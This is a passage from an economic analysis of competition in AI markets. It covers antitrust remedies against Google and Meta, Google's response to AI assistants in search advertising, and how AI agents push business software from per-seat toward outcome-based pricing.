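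The first and last proposals would miss much of what has happened in AI. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, and Microsoft never bought Inflection. A presumption against acquisitions could even encourage more licensing-and-hiring deals, unless American authorities treated them as mergers, as the British authority did. The access rule is closer to the problem, but as written it covers data and networks, while in AI the scarcest resource an incumbent can withhold is often computing capacity.

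The main objection to blocking acquisitions is that it could reduce funding for startups, since investors back them partly in the hope of selling them to a large firm. Lemley and Wansley accept this for startups in general but doubt that it would matter much in AI. Anthropic's latest private funding round gives their view some support. It raised $65 billion, only $5 billion of it from Amazon, and its investors were anticipating a public share sale. The objection is stronger for small startups that will never be able to go public.

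### Defaults and bundles

A large firm can also keep a challenger from reaching customers by paying to make its own product the default. Phone makers choose which assistant opens when someone presses a button, and many people never change it. The firm that earns the most from each user can usually pay the most for that position. If Google earns $50 a year from a user and a startup earns $20, Google can outbid the startup even when users prefer the startup's assistant. By early 2025, Google was paying Samsung to install Gemini on its phones.

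Bundling can shut out a startup's better product through price. Suppose an employer values the assistant in its office software at $15 a month per worker and a startup's assistant at $25, and each costs $20. If they are sold separately, the employer buys the startup's. If the office software includes its assistant at no visible extra charge, the startup's adds only $10 of value for $20, so the employer doesn't buy it. Customers may still gain, since one product can be simpler and cheaper to buy than two. Lemley and Wansley give the harmless example of spell-checking, which people once bought separately from Word.

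Authorities can require a firm to sell bundled products separately, but they tend to be slow. Slack, a maker of workplace messaging software, complained to the European Commission in 2020 that Microsoft was bundling Teams with its office programs. In September 2025, the Commission accepted Microsoft's promise to offer cheaper versions of those programs without Teams.

#### The Google search decision

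In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, largely by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. In his September 2025 decision on remedies, Mehta wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case. No witness at the original trial had described AI products as a near-term threat to search engines, but AI products dominated the hearing on remedies. Mehta therefore wanted both to restore competition in search and to stop Google from extending its dominance to AI assistants.

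The decision bans exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine, its Chrome browser and the Gemini app. Google cannot require phone makers to install Gemini as a condition of getting Google's app store, or stop them from also offering a rival assistant. It must share some search data with qualifying competitors, which may include AI developers. But it can still pay for default placement, and it did not have to sell Chrome. Mehta feared that ending the payments would hurt the phone and browser makers that rely on them. The court also showed restraint because the new AI developers had more money and better technology than almost any search company that had challenged Google in decades.

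In December 2025 the court limited default contracts to one year, so that competitors could bid again. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government in February. The decision removes the strongest contractual barriers, but Google still has a larger budget than its rivals. A startup benefits from a yearly auction only if it earns enough from each user to make a serious bid, or if the phone maker values a better assistant more than the extra money Google would pay.

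#### Access in Europe

European authorities have focused on whether rival AI assistants can reach people through products that a competitor owns. Meta changed its terms to bar companies from offering general-purpose chatbots through WhatsApp's business tools from January 2026, while its own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in the app. The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms there while it investigated. In February 2026 the Commission said it intended to impose a similar order. In March Meta offered to let rivals back in for a year for a fee, though a high enough fee would have the same effect as a ban.

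For Google, the Commission instead used the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for the largest platforms. In January 2026 it began two proceedings to specify what Google must do. One concerns giving other AI services the same access to Android's features as Gemini has. The other concerns the search data that Google must share, including whether chatbot makers qualify for it. This approach resembles Lemley and Wansley's access rule, except that the Commission can act without evidence that a particular refusal harmed a particular startup.

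### Telling support from capture

Without the cloud providers' money, OpenAI and Anthropic might never have become serious competitors. OpenAI was short of cash when Microsoft first invested, and Google later released its own chatbot in response to ChatGPT. Both developers now buy computing power from several firms and compete with their backers, which makes it hard to argue that the incumbents have gained control of them.

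It is weaker evidence that such funding is harmless in general, because OpenAI and Anthropic are the great successes, and their size allowed them to negotiate. Inflection also took Microsoft's money, and most of its staff ended up working at Microsoft. Microsoft left OpenAI's board during the FTC's inquiry, and might have kept more control if regulators had not been watching.

The terms on which a developer renews its contracts help show whether an investor is mainly supporting it or has captured it. A supportive investor's restrictions should loosen as the developer finds other suppliers, as Microsoft's did. If the investor has captured the developer, we would expect the restrictions to remain even as the developer grows, or new funding to require the developer to stay out of the investor's markets.

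A developer's product plans give more direct evidence. Researchers could compare what funded and unfunded developers were building before and after an investment, and check whether the funded ones dropped products that threatened their backers. The best-known cases so far suggest that they don't, since Anthropic is leasing data centres of its own and OpenAI is designing devices.

Authorities could also compare the prices and waiting times that cloud providers give developers for the same chips, depending on whether the provider owns a stake in the developer. They could check whether employees who saw a partner's confidential figures also worked on a competing model. The FTC can demand such records, and it already holds much of what its staff collected.

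When a large firm licenses a startup's technology and hires its staff, it matters what happens to the startup's product. Lemley and Wansley cite research finding that many acquisitions in which the buyer shelved a competing project were priced just below the threshold for notifying the government. The equivalent warning sign in AI would be a large firm paying a lot to license technology it never uses.

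## Have AI assistants displaced web search?

Google can pay to be the default search engine on a phone, but it gets little for its money if people then read an AI answer with fewer ads. This makes search the hardest test of counter-positioning in AI. Google knew how to build a product like ChatGPT, but that kind of product threatened its main source of profit.

AI assistants have not displaced web search so far. Google's search revenue reached a record in the quarter to September 2026, and people are searching more than before. But a growing part of Google's search engine is itself an AI assistant, and Google admits that it earns less from that part.

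### How search advertising earns money

An advertiser tells Google which searches it wants to appear beside and how much it will pay for a click. When someone makes one of those searches, Google runs an auction among the advertisers who chose it. The highest bid doesn't always win, because Google earns nothing from an ad that nobody clicks. Google considers each bid alongside the chance of a click and the quality of the ad and the page it links to.

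Suppose someone searches for running shoes. One shop bids $3 a click and would get two clicks from every 100 people who saw its ad. Another bids $2 and would get four. Showing the first ad to 100 people could earn Google $6, and showing the second could earn $8, so the second shop gets the better place. It pays roughly the minimum needed to stay ahead, $1.50 a click.

Thompson, writing in Stratechery, considers this a nearly perfect business model because "users picked the winner of an auction". Google can show several shops without knowing which is best, and the shops keep bidding because any of them might get the customer.

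An assistant that recommends one pair of shoes leaves fewer ad slots to sell, and a user who is satisfied with the answer has little reason to click on anything. The assistant could recommend whichever shop paid the most, but people expect search to be objective and would probably stop trusting it. Placing a labelled ad beside the answer avoids this problem, though the user may already have stopped searching after reading the answer.

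### Revenue and cost per search

Google said in March 2025 that it handles more than five trillion searches a year. Its search revenue for 2025 was about $225 billion, so an average search brought in at most about 4.5 cents. AI answers were much more expensive to produce at first. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search.

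The table uses that average and Hennessy's ratio. The other numbers are assumptions, because Google doesn't publish them: an ordinary search costs a fifth of a cent to run, advertisers pay 90 cents a click, and an AI answer halves the number of clicks. The last column shows what remains before subtracting staff costs, payments to phone makers and other expenses.

| Per 1,000 searches | Ad clicks | Ad revenue | Computing cost | Left over |
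|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results | 50 | $45 | $2 | $43 |
| AI answers at 2023 costs | 25 | $22.50 | $20 | $2.50 |
| AI answers, 80% cheaper to produce | 25 | $22.50 | $4 | $18.50 |
| Cheaper AI answers with better ads | 40 | $36 | $4 | $32 |

At 2023 costs, switching entirely to AI answers would have eliminated almost all the profit in this example. If Google discounts future money at 10% a year, $2.50 a year forever is worth $25 today, less than one year of the old $43. Google would have done better to keep its old results page even if it expected to lose every user after one year.

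Once answers cost 80% less to compute, the threshold for copying falls to a loss of about 13% of searches a year, and if ads also improve, it falls to about 3%. But more than half of the original drop in profit comes from missing clicks, which cheaper computing can't restore.

### What Google delayed and what it copied

Google announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not open it to the public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told employees that the company had to be more careful than a startup because a wrong answer would do more harm to its reputation. Google therefore had a reason to wait besides cost, and it faced the same conflict that IBM had faced over unreliable PCs.

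Google first offered its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023 on a separate website, leaving the search page and its ads unchanged. Two months later, it let volunteers try AI summaries in search. In May 2024, eighteen months after ChatGPT's launch, it released the summaries to the general public in the US as AI Overviews. After one summary included advice to put glue on pizza, Google reduced the kinds of searches that produced them.

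AI Overviews protect much of Google's old search business because they appear on a page that still has links and ads. Thompson judged in June 2025 that Google had so far kept up its advertising income per search with them. AI Mode, which replaces the usual page of links with a conversation, puts more of that income at risk. Google opened it to all American users in May 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Is AI Mode doomed?*). In September 2025, Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind posted that AI Mode would become the default, then explained two days later that he hadn't meant it would replace the main search engine.

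Google expanded AI Mode worldwide in October 2025. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that by July 2026 AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users and Google had combined it with AI Overviews in a single search experience. He added that an AI Mode answer cost less to produce than at any time since the launch. Google had thus copied most of ChatGPT's approach within three years, while its cost per answer fell.

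### How many people use the assistants

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gave a total of 1.2 billion. Google's Gemini app had 650 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025 and passed a billion a year later, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

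These counts are not comparable, because OpenAI counts users by the week and Google by the month. For example, an app that 40 people use every week and another 60 use in just one week of the month has 100 monthly users, but only about 55 in a typical week. Gemini's weekly count would almost certainly be lower than its monthly one, so ChatGPT's lead is larger than it looks.

User counts for AI features inside search are an even weaker measure of preference. AI Overviews have more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*, but many of them just searched for something and found a summary at the top of the page.

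The number of questions people ask is a better measure of where their attention goes. The research firm Comscore estimated that ChatGPT's share of American prompts to seven assistants fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Rijo notes that Comscore did not disclose its sample size or margin of error, but a change this large is unlikely to be noise alone. Thompson had expected ChatGPT to extend its lead among consumers, but Google seems to have narrowed it, at least in the United States.

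Even an exact count of prompts wouldn't measure lost searches, because people also ask ChatGPT to edit letters, write programs and discuss their problems, none of which they would have typed into Google. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that about 24% of messages sought information in mid-2025, up from 14% a year earlier. Only about 2% concerned products to buy, and advertisers pay most for searches of that kind. An assistant could therefore replace many Google searches before Google's advertising income fell noticeably.

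### What happened to Google's search revenue

| Quarter | Search revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Gemini's monthly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | About $56.6 billion | 14.5% | 650 million |
| October to December 2025 | About $63.1 billion | 17% | Over 750 million |
| January to March 2026 | About $60 billion | 19% | Not published |
| April to June 2026 | $63.27 billion | 17% | 950 million |
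| July to September 2026 | $63.35 billion | 12% | Over 1 billion |

Google's search revenue growth accelerated for four quarters while AI Overviews and AI Mode spread, then eased to 17% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Google Search Revenue Growth Eases After A Year Of Acceleration* (Southern, 2026). Anyone who predicted in 2023 that chatbots would quickly shrink Google's main business was wrong.

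Revenue in the latest quarter was almost the same as in the previous one, whereas it had risen by about 4% between the same two quarters a year earlier. Growth of 17% would have brought in about $2.8 billion more. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, blamed "lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode", according to Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026). Alphabet's shares fell by 12.6% the next day, their largest one-day fall since the company went public in 2004.

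Alphabet's quarterly filing supports Schindler's explanation. Rijo reports that paid clicks on Google's own properties rose by 8% in the quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months of the year, which implies growth of 12% or 13% in the first half. The average price of a click rose by 4% in both periods, so the whole slowdown came from clicks. Xinhua reports that the number of searches grew at its fastest rate in five years, so people probably clicked on fewer ads per search. This inference is less certain because the click figures also cover Gmail, Google Maps and the app store.

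Some advertisers have started to move their spending away from search. Marshall Evans, a marketer who works with small businesses, told the New York Times that he had cut one client's search advertising from $2,000 a month to $500 and moved the money to Reddit and streaming services (Landymore, 2026, *Google’s Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*). His experience can't be typical yet, because total clicks and prices have both risen. Search's share of Alphabet's revenue has fallen below half largely because the cloud business doubled, though Landymore treats the drop as ominous.

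Schindler told investors most AI Mode searches are "incremental", meaning that people would not have made them otherwise. He also said many come from people who are starting to decide what to buy. AI Mode questions are about three times as long as ordinary searches, and an advertiser might learn more from a longer question about planning a kitchen than from the single word "oven".

Extra searches can make up for the lower income from each one if they replace few enough ordinary searches. In the third row of the earlier example, 1,000 AI searches leave Google with $18.50, and Google loses 4.3 cents for each ordinary search they replace. AI Mode therefore adds to profit only if fewer than 430 of the 1,000 replace an ordinary search. Schindler's statement implies that fewer than 500 do, so the result could be either a gain or a small loss.

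This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. As in Gilbert and Newbery's model, Google would also have lost revenue by doing nothing, because some of those ordinary searches would have gone to ChatGPT. Google gives up no old revenue by keeping users who would otherwise have switched.

Google has kept expanding AI Mode despite the market's reaction. On October 30, a user posted a screenshot with the AI Mode button missing from the search bar, and several news sites treated it as a possible retreat. Rijo points out that the same user still had the button in other sessions, that Google tests such changes constantly, and that it brought AI Mode ads to ten more countries that week. *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Google is also introducing ads in the United States that appear during longer conversations.

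### OpenAI starts to sell ads

Altman called advertising a "last resort" in 2024. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and it began in February with American adults on the free plan and the cheapest subscription. The ads are labeled and appear below ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI promised that they would not influence the answers. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, but answering their questions takes computing power, so OpenAI needs another way to cover the cost.

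Selling ads in ChatGPT weakens OpenAI's counter-positioning against Google. When ChatGPT earned money only from subscriptions, a Google executive could fear that matching it meant giving up advertising. If both firms put ads beside AI answers, Google has to adapt its business model but not abandon it. Google also has millions of advertisers, an established auction and long experience of predicting clicks, all of which OpenAI has to develop. OpenAI's first advertisers reportedly paid for views rather than clicks, so they bore the risk that nobody would respond.

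The replacement effect still favours OpenAI. It has no older ads to lose, so everything a ChatGPT ad earns is new revenue. A format that earns half as much as a search ad could be a good business for OpenAI but reduce Google's revenue if it replaced search ads.

Ads may also expose OpenAI to counter-positioning by competitors. Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, used a Super Bowl commercial in February 2026 to promise that Claude would have no ads. OpenAI would find this hard to match if it came to depend on advertising. Google could use its search profits to keep the Gemini app free of ads for a while, and Rijo found no mention of ads in the app in Alphabet's October results. But even Google has limited free Gemini accounts to its lightest model since October 9.

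OpenAI is also trying to earn money from purchases. It has arrangements with Etsy, Shopify and Walmart that let people buy products inside ChatGPT, according to *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a paper by the research centre ICLE, which is wary of regulating AI markets early. Google responded by working with many of the same retailers on an open standard for purchases through Search and Gemini. OpenAI also has its own web browser, Atlas, so it no longer depends entirely on other firms' products to reach people.

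### Websites lose visits whether or not Google loses revenue

A recipe site earns money when someone visits it. If Google summarises the recipe and places an ad for saucepans beside the summary, the site loses the visit while Google still gets paid. Google's revenue therefore doesn't show how websites are doing.

The Pew Research Center (2025) examined the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025. People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to a Google page with an AI summary, and in 15% of visits to a page without one. They clicked a link inside the summary about 1% of the time. Part of the difference may arise because Google is more likely to show a summary for questions that can be answered in a few sentences. *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* (Montti, 2026) describes a later study that tracked more than 1,000 users and also found that Google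 sent fewer clicks to websites.

Google says it still sends a great deal of traffic to websites. In October 2025 it spoke of "billions of clicks to sites every day", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*, and in July 2026 Pichai said that AI features alone were sending billions a week. Neither figure shows whether clicks have fallen. Five trillion searches a year is almost 14 billion a day, so daily clicks could fall from six billion to three billion and Google's October statement would still be true. It would be more useful to compare clicks per search for similar questions before and after AI summaries were introduced.

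Google's advertising on other companies' sites offers a little more evidence. Rijo reports that Google showed 14% fewer ads across its partner network in the third quarter of 2026. AdSense, which serves websites, shrank, while the part of the network that serves mobile apps grew. Fewer visits to websites would produce this pattern, but so would websites moving to another advertising network.

Websites have little bargaining power because they would lose too much by blocking Google's crawler. Google still has reason to care about them, because its AI answers depend on people continuing to publish recipes, reviews and news, and some will stop if nobody visits their sites. Each AI developer gains from using this material today, but the harm from losing it would come later and be shared by all of them, so none has much incentive to protect publishers on its own.

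### How well counter-positioning explains the case

Google had good reason to hesitate under the conditions for refusing to copy. AI answers cost more and earned less than ordinary search results, and they would have hurt an extremely profitable business. Google's actions fit this explanation, since it first kept its chatbot separate from search, then added summaries that left the ads in place, and only later offered a full conversation. But worries about errors would have led Google to take much the same steps, so the dates alone can't show how much of the delay came from protecting revenue.

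Google then copied AI assistants anyway, because conditions were better for it than they had been for Blockbuster. The cost of producing answers fell quickly, partly through progress in chips and models that all developers shared. Google could show AI answers alongside ordinary results, and show more ads where people wanted to buy something. It also had enough cash to accept lower income from some searches for several years.

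The delay still hurt Google, because OpenAI gained hundreds of millions of users while Google was experimenting with volunteers. The two companies now compete for those users' attention every week. *Disruptive Timing* predicts that a late incumbent wins back relatively little. Gemini's rising share of American prompts suggests that Google's distribution and research have let it do better than that. Judge Mehta's ban on exclusive contracts may also have helped, since it gives Google more reason to improve the product itself.

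Google has not yet shown that it can earn as much from an AI answer as from a page of links. If AI Mode's share of searches keeps growing and its revenue per search stays low, Google's search revenue could stop growing or begin to fall even if it keeps its users. Revenue per search is therefore the number to watch, but Alphabet does not publish it. The closest substitute is to compare growth in paid clicks with growth in searches.

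AI agents could change the calculation again, because an agent that buys running shoes for someone doesn't look at ads. Pichai said in October 2026 that Google would bring agents that complete tasks into search, with the product first, "followed by monetization". The shop in the earlier auction paid $1.50 a click, so if one click in ten led to a sale, it paid $15 per customer. Google could try to collect the same $15 as a commission. But if the agent looks for the lowest total price, shops will have more reason to cut the price of the shoes by $15 than to pay it to Google.

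## Do AI agents undermine software sold by the seat?

AI answers put Google's advertising at risk. Companies that sell business software depend instead on a monthly fee for each employee who uses the program. Salesforce, which sells programs for tracking customers and sales, grew large on this seat pricing. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task itself instead of helping a person do it. If agents do half the work of a customer's staff, that customer needs about half as many seats.

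Agents undermine seat pricing, most clearly in customer service. Their effect on the companies that sell seats depends on what those companies can charge for an agent's work. In 2026, investors feared far more damage to the large sellers than was visible in their revenue.

### From seats to outcomes

Intercom, which makes customer service software, faced the problem early. In 2023 it launched Fin, an agent that answers customers' questions. Stripe, which handles Intercom's billing, says a company with 1,000 support staff might eventually need only 200. If Intercom had charged by the seat, its income would have fallen as Fin improved.

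It considered charging for each conversation, but customers were reluctant to pay for answers that might be wrong. It settled on outcome pricing, which means charging for each completed piece of work.

Fin charges $0.99 per outcome, normally a resolved query. A query counts as resolved if the person confirms that the answer helped or doesn't ask for more help within 24 hours. If the person returns to the same conversation later, Fin cancels the charge. It charges nothing when someone asks for a human. But an outcome doesn't always mean that the problem was solved, because Fin also charges when a frustrated person gives up and when it completes a procedure that the company using Fin designed to end with a human taking over.

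Zendesk, another customer service company, also charges per resolution. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* says that a language model checks whether each query was resolved. The price is $1.50 for customers who commit to a volume in advance and $2.00 for others, according to eesel AI's *Understanding Zendesk AI pricing*. The guide also says that a person who writes by both email and chat can count as two conversations. It reports that customers have paid for 1.3 to 1.6 resolutions per person helped, or $1.95 to $2.40 at the lower price.

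Salesforce prices its agent, Agentforce, in several ways. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists $2 per conversation, $500 for 100,000 credits, or a flat $125 per user per month. When Salesforce (2025) introduced the credits, it explained that one action, such as updating a customer's record, uses 20 of them, or $0.10. It has since added a price per resolution, which Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce's users, considers still somewhat experimental.

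The table compares these prices for 1,000 conversations. It assumes that the agent resolves 600 of them and performs five actions in each.

| Seller and unit | List price | Total bill | Cost per resolved query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin, per outcome | $0.99 | $594 | $0.99 |
| Zendesk, per resolution, with a commitment | $1.50 | $900 | $1.50 |
| Salesforce, per conversation | $2.00 | $2,000 | $3.33 |
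| Salesforce, per action | $0.10 | $500 | $0.83 |

The ranking depends on the assumptions. With six actions per conversation instead of five, Salesforce's per-action pricing would cost slightly more than Fin's. A buyer can't know the number of actions until the agent is running.

Outcome pricing also moves the risk of failure from the buyer to the seller, who pays for the computing power used in failed attempts. If each conversation costs the seller 24 cents and the agent resolves 60% of them, each resolution costs 40 cents. At a 40% success rate, it costs 60 cents. The seller therefore has a strong reason to improve the agent, but also a reason to define success generously, since it decides which conversations count as resolved.

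### When can an incumbent recover the lost profit?

In a hypothetical example, a customer has 100 support staff and receives 50,000 queries a month. It pays a software vendor $150 a month for each seat. At a margin of 80%, the vendor makes a monthly profit of $12,000. An AI agent then resolves 60% of the queries, the customer keeps 40 staff, and the vendor's monthly profit on seats falls to $4,800.

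The vendor can try to recover the missing $7,200 by selling the agent itself. The agent resolves 30,000 queries a month, and each resolution costs the vendor $0.40. The vendor must therefore earn $0.24 on each resolution, so it must charge $0.64.

| Who sells the agent, and at what price | Profit on seats | Profit on resolutions | Vendor's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival, at any price | $4,800 | None | $4,800 |
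| The vendor, at $0.50 | $4,800 | $3,000 | $7,800 |
| The vendor, at $0.64 | $4,800 | $7,200 | $12,000 |
| The vendor, at $0.99 | $4,800 | $17,700 | $22,500 |

The vendor gains by copying only if the price is above $0.64. Below that, copying leaves it worse off than before, but as long as the price is above $0.40, it still does better than if a rival made the sale. A startup has no seats to lose, so it can make money at any price above $0.40. Counter-positioning therefore works between $0.40 and $0.64, where the startup profits and the vendor ends up worse off whether or not it copies.

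The vendor should sell its own agent once rivals are winning its customers fast enough, as in the general threshold for copying. At a price of $0.50 and a discount rate of 10%, that point comes when about 14% of such customers are turning to a rival's agent each year.

At Fin's price of $0.99 per resolution, the vendor would almost double its profit. It can charge that much because the agent replaces wages as well as software. Each worker in the example handles 500 queries a month, so if a worker costs the employer $4,000 a month, each query costs $8, about eight times Fin's price. But competition between sellers will also affect the price. If several of them can produce a resolution for $0.40, customers have no reason to keep paying $0.99.

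The break-even price also rises with the price of a seat. The 24 cents is the profit of $120 per seat spread over 500 queries. A vendor that charged $400 a seat with the same margin made 64 cents per query, so it would need $1.04 per resolution, more than Fin charges now. Cheaper computing would reduce the other 40 cents but not the 64 cents. Vendors with the most expensive seats therefore have the strongest reason to delay.

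The example probably overstates the loss of seats, because an agent tends to resolve the easy queries first. If the remaining 20,000 each take 50% longer to answer, the customer needs 60 staff, and the break-even price drops to $0.56.

### Most sellers combine old and new prices

Few software companies have switched entirely to charging for outcomes. 钛媒体's *2026企业软件AI发展趋势报告* (2026) covers 186 business software groups, of which 61 have disclosed how they charge for AI. Of these, 22 combine two or more methods, 20 charge by usage, 13 charge only a subscription, and six charge for outcomes or take a share of the results. The project management company monday.com, for example, now sells seats for people and credits for AI, according to Frontier's *Salesforce and monday.com Shift AI Agent Pricing Beyond Seats* (2026).

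Per-seat pricing persists partly because it lets customers know their bill in advance. Microsoft said in March 2026 that its customers still preferred to pay per user. Charging by outcome is also difficult because outcomes are hard to define outside a few kinds of work. A software vendor and buyer can agree on whether a customer got a refund, but they may never agree on whether an agent wrote a good marketing plan.

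Even some of Fin's customers struggled to predict their bills. Intercom let them buy a year's worth of resolutions in advance and move money they had committed to seats into resolutions, deliberately helping them give up its older product. After Adobe moved to subscriptions, its customers kept paying for the same programs, but customers are unlikely to buy back a seat that an agent has replaced.

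Intercom later renamed itself Fin, and in June 2026 Salesforce (2026) announced that it would buy the company for about $3.6 billion. Salesforce already had Agentforce, but it wanted a product that smaller companies could set up quickly. It expected to complete the purchase by the end of January 2027.

The deal gives a large seller of seats a product priced by outcome and a team that has already moved from one pricing model to the other. Gilbert and Newbery would expect an incumbent to spend most heavily when a deal shuts out competitors, but this one leaves other agents in the market. Zendesk remains a competitor, as does Sierra, a startup whose annual recurring revenue rose from $200 million in May to more than $400 million in October, according to 钛媒体.

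### The 2026 fall in software shares

Investors reacted to agents before the effects could appear in company accounts. The S&P 500 software and services index fell more than 33% from its peak in late October 2025 to April 2026, according to 第一财经's *软件股的AI焦虑又来了，Astra成了新变量* (2026). One important cause was Anthropic's release of more capable products, which made investors wonder how much software Anthropic's customers would still need.

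Shares recovered when companies reported good first-quarter results, fell again, and recovered again in the summer. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can fill in online forms and update customer records by itself. On September 8 shares fell about 4% at Salesforce and about 5% at ServiceNow, which sells software for running IT departments and other internal services.

钛媒体 uses a broader, equally weighted index of 153 software companies, which fell 23.8% by April 10 and had risen 25% from its low by November 10. The article concludes that events have disproved the fear that AI would replace software. That goes too far, because the index was still about 5% below where it started, and an average can hide large losses at the companies most dependent on seats.

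Share prices reflect what investors expect, and those expectations have been unstable. Salesforce's shares rose by as much as 14% after its August results and fell by more than 10% after its December results. Contracts that last a year or more add to the uncertainty, because a customer that needs fewer support staff in March may keep paying for their seats until its contract ends. The seller's revenue can therefore look healthy for months after customers have stopped needing some of what they bought.

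### Three sets of results in December

Salesforce, the data company Snowflake and the AI software company C3.ai all reported results on December 2, 2026. Snowflake's shares rose more than 10% after hours, while C3.ai's fell more than 18%.

Salesforce had record third-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, 13% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Its operating margin improved, but cash from operations fell 29%. Informatica, a company it had bought, supplied $470 million of the revenue. In *AI软件股冰火两重天，华尔街担忧SaaS被颠覆*, 刘 (2026) calculates that growth without Informatica was about 9%. Salesforce also forecast less revenue for the next quarter than analysts had expected.

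Revenue growth of 9% rules out a collapse so far, but customers could still be giving up seats, because higher prices or new products can raise total revenue while the number of seats falls. Microsoft's figures are more useful because they separate revenue from users. Revenue from the business version of Microsoft 365 is growing much faster than the number of paying users.

Salesforce has stopped publishing its revenue from agents, which would be the best sign that it could replace lost seats. Faisal (2026), in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*, reports that Agentforce's annual recurring revenue had passed $1.5 billion in the previous quarter, which was only about 3% of the company's total but rising fast.

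In December Salesforce instead reported the number of tasks its AI had completed, 7.2 billion, up from 4 billion. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) notes that the earlier figure was restated. Salesforce had originally put it at 3.2 billion, so it must have changed how it counts tasks. The task count can also rise without income rising, because some customers pay a flat fee and others get free credits.

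C3.ai's revenue fell by about 29% to $53.2 million, and the company withdrew its forecast for the year. It had sold AI applications to large companies long before ChatGPT. Now it is folding them into C3 Code, a tool customers use to build their own. Its troubles suggest that an early start in AI offers little protection, but they are poor evidence on whether AI agents undermine software sold by the seat, because C3.ai is changing its product and business model at the same time.

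#### Why charging by use makes a difference

Snowflake stores companies' data and charges them mainly for the storage and computing they use. Its product revenue grew by 45%, compared with 29% a year earlier, and growth had sped up for four quarters in a row. Existing customers were also spending more.

An employee who wants to know why sales fell last month might open one chart, while an agent answering the same question may search the data dozens of times. Snowflake can charge for the computing behind every search. Its revenue doesn't depend on the number of employees using it, so it loses little revenue when a customer's staff shrinks. Agents are therefore a sustaining innovation for Snowflake, in Christensen's sense, though they may be disruptive for a company that sells seats.

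The extra revenue is less profitable, however. Snowflake's gross margin on its products fell from 76% to 72.6%, partly because AI work costs more to run. By those figures, its gross profit on products grew by about 39% while revenue grew by 45%. Snowflake also promised to spend billions of dollars on Microsoft's Azure cloud over about five years, so part of its gain will go to Microsoft.

A seller that charges by use also has less certain income. Customers can cut their use in a bad month without waiting for a contract to end, and a better agent may find the answer in five searches instead of fifty. According to 刘, Boston Consulting Group expects new AI products to have gross margins of 50% to 60% at first. It thinks some products built on the most advanced models may never reach the 80% to 90% common in older software. It recommends combining seat and usage charges for most valuable AI products.

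Pricing alone doesn't explain why Snowflake did better than Salesforce. Companies need well-organised data before agents can do much for them, so demand for Snowflake's product would probably have risen however it was priced. A better test would compare two companies that sell similar products over the same period, one charging by the seat and the other by use.

### Is the money leaving software budgets?

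Customers' purchasing records are more direct evidence. Zip makes software for managing company purchases. AI suppliers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Sierra and the coding-tool maker Cursor accounted for 8% of spending by Zip's customers, according to The Information's *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software*.

The figure shows that newcomers have won a substantial place in these companies' budgets, but it can't show what the companies would otherwise have bought. Zip's customers may also differ from other companies, and those that choose a modern purchasing system may well be quicker to adopt AI.

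In a survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, 55% of the money came from new budgets and 22% from existing software budgets. Of that 22%, 13 percentage points went to AI upgrades from the same vendor and only 9 to AI startups.

SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) reports Menlo's estimate that business spending on AI totals $176.8 billion in 2026, up from $33 billion in 2025. Nine per cent of that is about $16 billion. Gartner, a research and consulting company, forecasts that the market for business application software will grow by 13.3% a year, from $384.8 billion in 2024 to roughly $494 billion in 2026. By this rough calculation, startups have taken about 3% of the market from existing vendors.

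Such surveys probably understate the effect. A company that would have bought 200 more seats next year but buys an agent instead may report the agent as new spending. The seat vendor keeps its existing revenue but grows more slowly than it would have.

When the investment bank Jefferies asked chief information officers in March 2026 what they would cut most to pay for AI, 71% named IT services and the consultants who install systems, while 12% named back-office applications. This suggests that consultants are in more immediate danger than software companies. But the survey recorded intentions rather than purchases, and the back-office figure doesn't cover customer service, where agents replace the most seats.

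Software companies are acting as if the competition is serious. The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Workday and the design software company Figma have offered new discounts on AI products to customers who had become choosier and were tired of changing prices. Discounts are common for new products, so they don't prove that anyone is losing customers. But they matter for the earlier example, where the vendor would almost double its profit at a price of $0.99 but earn less than before at $0.60.

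Gartner (2026) estimated in July that agents could put up to $234 billion of spending on business applications at risk between then and 2030, about 20% of spending on applications that companies rent over the internet. Vendors would not lose all of this money, since Gartner expects them to take some of it from their own older products. It calls the change a "metamorphosis" rather than an apocalypse.

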